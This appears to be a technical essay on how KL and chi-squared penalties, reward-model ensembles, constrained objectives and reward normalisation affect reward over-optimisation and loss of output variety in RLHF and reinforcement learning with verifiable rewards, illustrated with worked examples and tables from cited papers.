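| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
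| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

In the glucose task, comparing situations made a large difference and the choice of divergence made little. Chi-squared was clearly better than KL in the gridworld, a small test environment where a robot waters tomatoes. But KL did slightly better in the pandemic simulation when the team compared situations without actions.

The last two rows have no RLHF entries because the distinction disappears in RLHF. If a prompt is the situation and a complete response is the action, the two policies face the same situations however they respond. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train models over long conversations or with tools. In ordinary RLHF, the chi-squared penalty did 0.13 points better than the KL penalty, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so this is weak evidence that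 chi-squared gives a better average. The chi-squared results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Both penalties did far better than no penalty.

### What limited preference data can justify

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at a chi-squared penalty by considering how far a reward model's accuracy extends beyond its training responses. They show that the average error of a model trained on the reference policy's responses can be roughly √(1 + χ²) times as large on another policy's responses, where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows with the uncertainty in the policy's reward.

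Adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, instead of replacing it, limits much more tightly how far the policy can raise a response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the reference model. With both penalties, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

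One of their examples shows the effect. The reference policy produces a decent response half the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and two rare ones 0.5% of the time each. The decent response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The reward model then has no data to distinguish the two, and may give the worthless rare response the top score. If it does, the optimal policies are as follows.

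| | Decent response | Overrated response | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL, β = 0.22 | 83% | 8% | 0.42 |
| KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With the KL penalty alone, the policy at β = 0.1 is worse than the reference. A better β avoids most of this decline here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more complex case in which no β does.

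Their algorithm makes a small change to DPO by adding the ratio itself to the log ratio in the loss. They prove that it does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the preference data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within limits. The number of comparisons needed also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer would not know.

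The extra penalty also makes the reward's effect harder to predict. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.1, the log-odds of the overrated response against the decent one rise by exactly 5, regardless of which other responses are possible. With chi-squared added, they rise by 1.12, and changing any other response's score would change that figure. Responses with equal scores still keep their reference odds, but for other pairs the reward no longer adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Multiplying two trained policies together and dividing by the reference policy would therefore no longer give the optimum for the sum of their rewards.

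## Why a penalty meant to preserve variety can leave a narrow policy

Studies often find that entropy falls in models trained with RLHF, and Chaudhari and colleagues list low output entropy among such models' characteristics. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality at the expense of diversity.

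Considering the two terms separately suggests that the KL penalty should counteract this. Optimising the preference reward alone gives a policy that always produces the single best-scoring response, so its entropy is zero. Optimising the penalty alone leaves the reference policy unchanged. Optimising both should give a policy between these two, with more variety at larger β.

The three-response example, with its ordinary response, good response and rare exploit, breaks this rule. The reference policy has an entropy of 0.36 nats, but the tilted policy at β = 1 has 0.86, more than either term gives alone. The reward evens out the distribution by moving probability away from a response that the reference policy wrote 90% of the time. As β falls further, entropy drops towards zero.

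Developers usually face mode collapse, in which the policy produces only a few of many equally good outputs even with the KL penalty on.

### Two good answers

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer A half the time and an equally good answer B 0.5% of the time. The other 49.5% of its responses are worthless and score 0. The tilted policy shifts the log-odds between A and B by the gap in their scores divided by β. The table shows the result when A and B score the same and when either scores 0.1 higher. At the values of β shown, the worthless responses have practically disappeared.

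| Score of A | Score of B | β | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 or 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.45% | 99.5% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.14% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 1 in 2.2 million |

When A and B score equally, A stays 100 times as likely as B whatever β is. Weakening the penalty removes the worthless responses, but it can't bring the probabilities of A and B closer together. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this case because it is the usual one with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. The imbalance comes from the reference policy, so if that policy split evenly between A and B, the optimal policy would too.

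At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of only 0.1 between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two good responses exactly the same score, so a small β leaves almost all the probability on whichever scores slightly higher.

If the rarer answer scores higher, one value of β makes the two equally likely:

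$$\beta=\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Here the formula gives 0.1/4.605, or about 0.022. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good regions, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference policy. The formula puts the switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

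A and B each keep at least a fifth of the output only when β is in a narrow range, from about 0.017 to 0.031. Other prompts will have different score gaps and reference odds, so a β that balances the answers to one prompt generally won't balance the answers to another.

### Non-zero probability is not useful probability

A formal result in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) seems to contradict all this. In the paper, one model learns to insert subtle errors into mathematical reasoning and another learns to detect them. Both are trained with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which the paper presents partly as protection against mode collapse. The result is that, at the optimum, every action the reference policy can take keeps a non-zero probability.

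The optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, because the tilt multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero. But that probability has no useful lower limit. If A and B started out equally likely and A's reward were 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy would write B about once in 10⁴³ responses, which no user could distinguish from never. Even with equal scores in the table above, a user who asked for ten responses would have less than a 10% chance of seeing B.

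The KL penalty does little to discourage a policy from dropping answers altogether. If a policy stops producing a set of responses with total reference probability m, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, its KL divergence from the reference is −ln(1 − m).

| Share of the reference policy's output that disappears | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
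| 50% | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.046 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.092 |

A policy could thus stop producing 99% of what the reference policy writes and incur a penalty of less than a tenth of a point. The divergence is an average over the trained policy's outputs, so responses it no longer writes do not enter the average. PPO also updates the policy only on responses that it samples, so once an answer has become too rare to turn up, nothing directly pushes it back towards its old probability.

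### Correcting the target

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the combined reward asks for a narrow policy, and that better optimisation would only deliver it more faithfully. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, the code picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely as the anchor, z, and replaces the score of every good response y with

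$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

In the example with equal scores and β = 0.05, A is the anchor and keeps its score of 1. B gets a bonus of 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23, which is exactly enough to make A and B equally likely.

Subtracting the KL penalty from this new score cancels log π_ref(y). For good responses, the only part of the penalty that still varies is −β log π(y), the entropy bonus that Jaques and colleagues separated out in 2016. MARA therefore still rewards variety among these responses, but no longer favours those that are more likely under the reference policy. Responses below the threshold still get the ordinary penalty.

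This has a drawback when the reward model makes mistakes. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, if the exploit had a reference probability of one in a million, the ordinary tilted policy would produce it 0.03% of the time. With a threshold of 1, MARA's target gives the exploit the same share as the good response, about 30%, although a real training run might never find the exploit. When the exploit's reference probability is 1%, MARA reduces its share to 30%, from 72% under the standard objective, because MARA also removes the exploit's advantage in score.

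*SAGE* (2026) instead uses a guide function to change the reference distribution, and reports gains on mathematics problems with both single and multiple attempts. The two approaches are closely related, because multiplying the reference probabilities by a function q has the same effect on the optimal policy as adding β log q to the reward.

### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The optimum explains less of the narrowing when rewards are verifiable, because it preserves the proportions among correct answers. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) looks for the cause in the model. With rewards of 1 and 0, every policy that is always correct earns the maximum reward, whether it writes one answer or thousands. The KL penalty distinguishes between these policies. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct,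 which keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions.

A language model may be unable to represent this distribution, because the probability it gives each early token has to account for everything that could follow. Always writing one memorised answer is much easier. As β falls, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in divergence, so a narrow policy that is nearly always right scores higher than a varied one that is sometimes wrong.

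Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference policy produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before, so the last token can depend on the first only through the middle one. The example is small enough to calculate the gradients exactly.

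| β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The reference policy has an entropy of about 3.1 nats, or about 2.0 when restricted to valid sequences. Removing wrong answers therefore explains some of the entropy lost in training, but the trained policy loses far more than that.

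Dymetman attributes the whole collapse to the model's limits, though he calls the argument a qualitative prediction and not a guarantee. The limits explain only part of it. A bigram model that is always valid can write at most three different sequences, one for each middle token, so the fall from nine sequences to three is unavoidable, but the further fall to one is avoidable. A model that starts with any token and copies it twice is also always valid, and it can write 000, 111 and 222 in the reference policy's proportions. Dymetman's figures imply that this policy diverges from the reference by about 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for a policy that writes only 000. The copying policy therefore has the higher combined reward at every β, yet gradient ascent ended up at the other one. At β = 0.01 the difference in combined reward was only about 0.004, which gives training only a weak push towards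 the copying policy.

### How training on the reward favours the more common answer

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why training might drop equally good answers. They consider a policy that has one adjustable parameter per outcome and follows the gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps, with no KL penalty. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, the reward minus the current average, then

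$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Two correct answers that earn the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger product of probability and advantage, so its probability grows relative to the other's. Suppose a policy begins with 30% on one correct answer, 20% on another and 50% on a wrong one. Solving the equation numerically shows that when the policy reaches 99% accuracy, the two correct answers have probabilities of about 82% and 17%.

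Sinha and colleagues say that this drift comes from the expected-reward objective itself and would occur with any optimisation algorithm. That goes too far. The natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities and not the parameters, gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=r_i-r_j$$

and two answers with equal rewards then keep their proportions. The objective permits the drift because it is indifferent between correct answers, but the update rule produces it.

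They also say that the equation holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding the penalty changes the objective, and in this simple setting any positive β would eventually bring the policy to the tilted optimum and restore the original proportions. The penalty acts slowly on answers that have nearly vanished, because its push on an answer's parameter is proportional to both β and the answer's current probability. A run that stops early can therefore leave the policy much narrower than its optimum.

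They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage of common answers. The policy then converges to giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. They estimate the current probability from how often the outcome occurs in a GRPO group. They tested this on grids with several equally good end points, using an entropy bonus with every method. On the two-dimensional grid, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one end point, while the scaled version covered them all and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

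The method works only when outcomes recur, as final answers or molecules can. When a preference reward scores free text, all the responses in a group will usually differ. Each then has the same estimated frequency, so the code multiplies every reward by the same number, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor.

### Telling the causes apart

Researchers often measure variety on mathematics problems by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Choice of Divergence* that training with verifiable rewards often improves pass@1 but worsens pass@k. Dymetman notes that pass@k sometimes falls below the base model's.

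The tilted policy cannot explain such a fall in pass@k on the training problems. If the reference policy sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails, the tilted policy is more likely to solve it on each attempt, and so more likely to succeed at least once in k independent attempts. A lower pass@k on these problems must come from limits on what the network can represent or from the path of training. On new problems, it could also come from poor generalisation.

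An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the path of training matters, although they use it to support their analysis of the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With the standard penalty and β from 0.001 to 0.03, every run but one ended up giving a single answer. Because the rewards were equal, the optimal policy would have kept the base model's proportions. Most of the runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, so a strong enough initial preference could explain those. It could not explain any run that settled on 2, because the optimum never reverses the reference policy's preference between equally rewarded answers. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

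A larger β did not reliably protect variety over this thirtyfold range. It did help in the paper's small simulation, where the reference probabilities were equal and the rewards were unequal. A higher β kept more of the high-scoring answers in that simulation, but it also left more probability on low-scoring ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes the loss of variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it minimises a divergence averaged over the policy's own outputs, which lets the policy concentrate on some regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model can closely match its target whichever direction it minimises. Both can be right, because Kruszewski and colleagues' concern applies when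 the model cannot match the target. In Dymetman's bigram model, switching to a divergence averaged over the target's outputs kept much more variety, but only 39% of the resulting policy's sequences were valid, barely more than the reference policy's 35%.

Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the target policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal probability becomes βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If A and B score equally, A is still 100 times as likely as B, as in the reference policy. But the probability ratio no longer depends exponentially on the score gap. When B leads by 0.1 at β = 0.01, A gets 5% of the output, compared with 0.45% under the usual penalty. More variety is not always useful. In mathematics training with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the usual direction worked better,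 and suggests that the reverse kept entropy higher than the task needed.

GX-Chen and colleagues' test with a learned preference reward is closest to RLHF. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' chat requests and evaluated it on creative questions, using a second reward model as an independent check. One of their baselines, RLOO, is the simple form of REINFORCE that Shah and colleagues used.

| | Independent reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
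|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard methods barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer, which had a standard error of about 0.25. MARA with the usual penalty did not clearly change this number either, but MARA with the reversed penalty increased it more. Every method made word sequences more varied and meaning less varied, so whether training had narrowed the policy depended on which was measured.

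## What happens when terms are added or removed

Comparing MARA with the standard objective measures the effect of only one change, because both include the KL penalty. The fourth test of additivity, whether two effects add, requires four results: one with neither term, one with each term alone and one with both. Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gives three of these for the preference reward and the KL penalty. The remaining result, with the penalty alone, needs no run because a penalty on distance from the starting policy leaves that policy unchanged when there is no other term.

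| Win rate against reference responses | Without preference reward | With preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without KL penalty | 26.3% | 44.2% |
| With KL penalty | 26.3% (no training) | 52.8% |

Statisticians measure the interaction between two treatments as the result with both, minus each single result, plus the result with neither:

$$I=B_{\text{both}}-B_{\text{first alone}}-B_{\text{second alone}}+B_{\text{neither}}$$

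Here it is 52.8 − 44.2 − 26.3 + 26.3 = 8.6 percentage points. Additive effects would give zero.

An interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, either of two changes alone raises this to 73.1%, and both together raise it to 88.1%. The additive prediction is 96.2%, so the interaction is −8.1 points. In log-odds, the four results are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction is zero. The interaction in the table, however, is present on every scale, because the penalty has no effect alone, so any effect it has with the reward is an interaction.

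Researchers can't learn much more than that from a table in which one treatment has no effect by itself. They can learn more by keeping the preference reward on throughout and varying two other parts of the objective, each of which has an effect without the other.

### The KL penalty and an ensemble of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the penalty together with another defence against faulty reward models. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in one of three ways: the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance,

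$$r_{\text{uncertainty}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last two are conservative, because a response scores well only if all or most of the models give it a high score. With the mean, one model that badly overrates a response can still raise the average.

The set-up followed Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. PPO ran for 3,000 steps. The paper plots the gold scores as curves and bars, so the table below records whether they declined during training.

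| | No KL penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |
| Conservative ensemble | Over-optimises less | Does not over-optimise |

The penalty of 0.01 did not noticeably lower the ensembles' final gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty twenty times as strong, β = 0.2, which greatly lowered the gold score. In the runs with noisy labels, the best final score for a single model came at β = 0.01, even though over-optimisation still occurred, so the stronger penalty reduced the score more than the over-optimisation it prevented.

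Additive effects could explain why only the combination of the ensemble and the penalty succeeds in the table, because "does not over-optimise" is a threshold. If the gold score normally falls by 0.5 from its peak, an ensemble that reduces the fall by 0.4 and a penalty that reduces it by 0.1 will together eliminate it, without either strengthening the other's effect.

The final gold scores are better evidence. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles matched or beat a single reward model at every penalty strength they tested, and by a large margin when the penalty was weak. An ensemble's benefit therefore depends on β. The two effects overlap rather than add, because both keep the policy away from responses that a single faulty model would overrate.

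The three-response example shows how this can happen. Suppose one reward model scores the exploit at 3, as before, but the other four score it at 1, 1, 0 and 0. All five score the good response at 1 and the ordinary one at 0. Taking the lowest of the five scores reduces the exploit's reward to 0. The mean gold reward of the tilted policy is then as follows.

| Mean gold reward | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
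|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| Lowest of five scores | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The ensemble adds 0.04 under the strong penalty and 1.02 under the weak one. It also reverses the effect of weakening the penalty by lowering β, which does harm with one reward model but helps with the ensemble. A developer who tuned β for a single reward model and then added an ensemble would be using the wrong value.

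The ensemble in this example would need no KL penalty, but real ensembles still over-optimised without one. A likely reason is that Coste and colleagues' five models shared their training data and most of their initial weights, so they could share mistakes too. If every member overrates a response, the lowest score is too high and the variance is small. The KL penalty still discourages such a response if the reference policy rarely writes it.

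The variance during training fits this account. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores for the policy's outputs grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when PPO maximised the mean, but by only about 20% when PPO maximised the mean minus a small multiple of the variance. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced the final variance slightly. So the penalty has a little of the same effect as the ensemble, and presumably also helps with errors the members share, which the ensemble cannot do.

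Best-of-n sampling gave a simpler result. Up to 12,500 samples, which is 8.4 nats, neither conservative ensemble over-optimised, and there was no penalty to help them. All three ways of combining scores beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, though the mean did over-optimise when labels were noisy. PPO travels much further from the reference than best-of-n can, which may be why the ensemble alone was enough in one case and not in the other. (The two sets of divergences are not on the same scale, because the team estimated PPO's from half the squared log ratio.)

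Coste and colleagues also varied the reward model's size and the amount of preference data. They found that an ensemble still helps with larger models and more data, and call its gains orthogonal to both. Additivity is a stronger claim, because it requires the ensemble to help by the same amount at every model size and amount of data. Most of the PPO comparisons used a single seed, so small interactions would be hard to detect.

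### Does a peak found for one reward hold in a sum?

Developers often combine several rewards, each for a different quality. Every imperfect reward has a point beyond which further optimisation does harm. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers can find that point for each reward separately, then train on the sum until each reward reaches its own limit.

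They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the words and phrasing of the real one. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of several other measures of text quality and variety as the gold standard. They ran PPO five times on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold-standard score rose and then fell.

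They then plotted the gold score of every run against both rewards at once and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at different reward values from the two separate peaks. When they later trained on both rewards, using the values at the joint peak as targets gave better results than using those at the separate peaks.

Correlation between rewards explains how the separate peaks can mislead. A run on METEOR alone also changes the intent score. If the run passes through tilted policies, the covariance rule says that for a small tilt, each unit of METEOR gained brings

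$$\frac{\text{Cov}(r_{\text{METEOR}},r_{\text{intent}})}{\text{Var}(r_{\text{METEOR}})}$$

units of intent. The gold score in that run therefore reflects changes in both rewards, even though training asked for only one.

As a made-up example, let m and i be the gains in METEOR and intent, and let the gold gain be m + i − m²/2 − i²/2. No term contains both m and i, and the maximum is 1, at m = i = 1. Suppose training on either reward also changes the other by a fixed fraction of the trained reward's gain.

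| Movement of the other reward | Peak found alone | Gold gain with both rewards at their separate peaks |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| +½ | 1.2 | 0.96 |

If the rewards rise together, the improvement in intent during a run on METEOR alone keeps adding to the gold score after METEOR has passed its best value, so the peak appears too late. If they conflict, the loss in intent makes the peak appear too early. The peaks found in separate runs are correct only if optimizing one reward does not change the other and the gold score has no interaction term between them.

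What I find most useful about Moskovitz's result for the question of prediction is that it cuts both ways.

A surface fitted only to runs on one reward at a time predicted the joint peak, although the separate peaks did not. The team only had to record both rewards in every run. The prediction does depend on the fit, and no single run had reached the surface's highest point.

To train towards the joint targets, Moskovitz and colleagues turned the usual objective round. The policy minimises its KL divergence from the initial model, on condition that each reward hits its target. The standard way to enforce such conditions gives every reward a weight and maximises

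$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]-\theta_i\big)-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where θ_i is the target for reward i. The code raises the weight μ_i while the reward is below its target and lowers it once the reward is above. For any fixed weights, this is the familiar combined reward with β = 1, and its optimum is the reference policy tilted by exp(Σμ_i r_i). The weights are not fixed, though. When two rewards are positively correlated, adding the second one lifts the first, so the first needs less weight to reach the same target. A weight that suits a reward alone would overshoot in the sum.

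Over five seeds, this method ended with a higher gold score than PPO with fixed weights, even though the team had chosen those weights from ten trial runs. A version that required each reward to reach at least its target did nearly as well, perhaps falling short because it let the intent score climb past the target. Setting the targets 10% lower gave a faster start but a lower final score, and setting them 10% higher brought back over-optimisation. When the team trained for three times as long, the method with targets held up better than PPO, whose fixed weights suited only the original length of training.

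These were small experiments with hand-made rewards, and the gold standard was an average of automatic measures. Dai and colleagues adapted the method to a single learned reward model to compare it with their own. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty to see where the gold score peaked, and took the most conservative value as the target. Setting the target still requires runs that can be checked against a gold standard, although with one reward there is no need to find a joint peak.

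### Normalising a sum of rewards

GRPO compares each response with others in a group. When there are several rewards, it usually sums them, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can hide differences that matter. Suppose a group has two responses, and there are two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both.

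The method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the response that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41. Finally, it rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

Consider four responses to one prompt. One is correct but badly formatted, two are well formatted but wrong, and one is neither.

| Response | Correct | Formatted | Advantage under GRPO | GRPO without dividing | Rewards normalised separately |
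|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.37 |

Before the batch step, the last column is exactly the sum of the advantages that GRPO would assign in two separate runs, one on correctness and one on format. Normalising each reward separately therefore makes the advantages additive at this stage of the update. They are not additive in ordinary GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward, and that depends on both rewards.

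*BalCapRL* (2026), a framework for training models to caption images, proves more generally that under GRPO, any two sets of scores with the same weighted total get the same advantage, however the individual scores differ. The paper describes this as discarding information, but a developer who chooses to maximise a weighted sum has already chosen to treat those sets of scores as equally good. Normalising each score separately gives response 1 more credit than responses 2 and 3 because correctness is rarer in the group, so it optimises something other than the stated sum.

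Normalising each reward separately does not distinguish every case either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They say that separate normalisation would make the advantages non-zero, but with equal weights the advantages stay at zero, because each response's two normalised rewards are equal and opposite.

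Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs, separate normalisation reached higher scores than GRPO on both. In mathematics training with a reward for keeping answers short, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with separate normalisation. Accuracy on AIME problems was also higher with separate normalisation, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

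Additivity alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as in DeepSeek-V3.2, also makes the advantages exactly additive. In the tool-calling task, a model trained this way matched the gain in correctness but did not learn the format. The likelier cause is that separate normalisation gives the two rewards equal spread, whereas correctness dominates a plain sum because its range is six times that of format.

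The weights developers put on rewards also predicted behaviour poorly. When one goal was much easier than another, the model often pursued the easy one whatever the weights. Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the easy reward only when the hard one had reached a threshold, so that a short wrong answer gets no reward for being short. This deliberately makes the rewards interact, and afterwards changes to the weights showed up more faithfully in the model's behaviour.

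The paper leaves the KL penalty out of its formulas, but normalisation also affects the penalty's relative strength, because GRPO subtracts the penalty after normalising the rewards. If a developer adds a second reward that has the same spread as the first and is uncorrelated with it, the standard deviation of the sum is √2 times that of the first reward alone. Normalisation then shrinks the first reward's contribution to 71% of its former size. The penalty stays the same size, so the first reward becomes weaker relative to it, even though β and both scores are unchanged.

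### A larger penalty or a pretraining term

The InstructGPT team added a pretraining term to recover performance that RLHF had reduced on public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They also tried a simpler possible fix, increasing the KL coefficient β.

Ouyang and colleagues found that adding the pretraining term worked better than increasing the KL coefficient. It reduced the drops in benchmark performance and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers' preference for the model's responses hardly changed.

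The KL penalty and the pretraining term both limit how far the policy moves from its earlier training, but they apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the supervised model only on responses to the prompts used in RLHF, so it has no direct effect on how the policy handles a benchmark passage unlike those prompts. Even an enormous β could only return the supervised model, along with any losses from supervised fine-tuning. A larger β also limits the improvements from the preference reward. The pretraining term acts directly on web text and constrains the policy on users' prompts less than a larger β would.

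The experiment compares the supervised model, the model trained with the preference reward and KL penalty, and the model trained with the pretraining term as well. The fourth test also requires a run with the pretraining term but no preference reward. Without that run, the results don't show whether the pretraining term repaired damage from RLHF or would have raised the benchmark scores by the same amount even with no preference reward.

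The answer also depends on the property measured and the size of the model. Adding the pretraining term had almost no effect on labellers' preferences. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, most of the RLHF models did slightly better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the pretraining term did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

### Taking the penalty away

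Removing the KL penalty has very different effects with learned and verifiable rewards. In Ackermann and colleagues' runs on school mathematics problems, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.5 points when the reward came from an automatic check and raised it by 53.6 points when it came from a language model acting as judge, an interaction of 54.1 points. Measuring accuracy on a different scale would not remove the interaction, because the two effects have opposite signs, though the 0.5-point drop may be noise.

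The main argument for leaving out the penalty, as DAPO does, is that a correct automatic check leaves little to exploit. Leaving it out also saves the cost of running the reference model on every response. A less convincing argument is that the penalty stops the policy from moving far enough to learn. With a reward of 1 or 0, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). To take a problem from a success rate of p to 99%, β must satisfy

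$$\beta\le\frac{1}{\ln\!\big(99\,(1-p)/p\big)}$$

If the reference policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, any β up to 0.109 is small enough. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the limit only falls to 0.054. At the small β values common in reasoning training, the penalty barely restricts the optimal policy's accuracy. If the penalty slows learning at those values, the cause must be how the policy changes during training.

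Leaving out the penalty does not remove every restraint, either. Suppose the reference policy is correct with probability p, and let π_c stand for that policy conditioned on being correct. For any policy π that is always correct,

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{p}+\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c)$$

so the smallest possible divergence is ln(1/p), and only π_c achieves it. With p = 10%, that is 2.3 nats. A policy that always wrote the same correct answer, one which the reference policy wrote once in a million attempts, would stand at 13.8 nats and earn the same reward.

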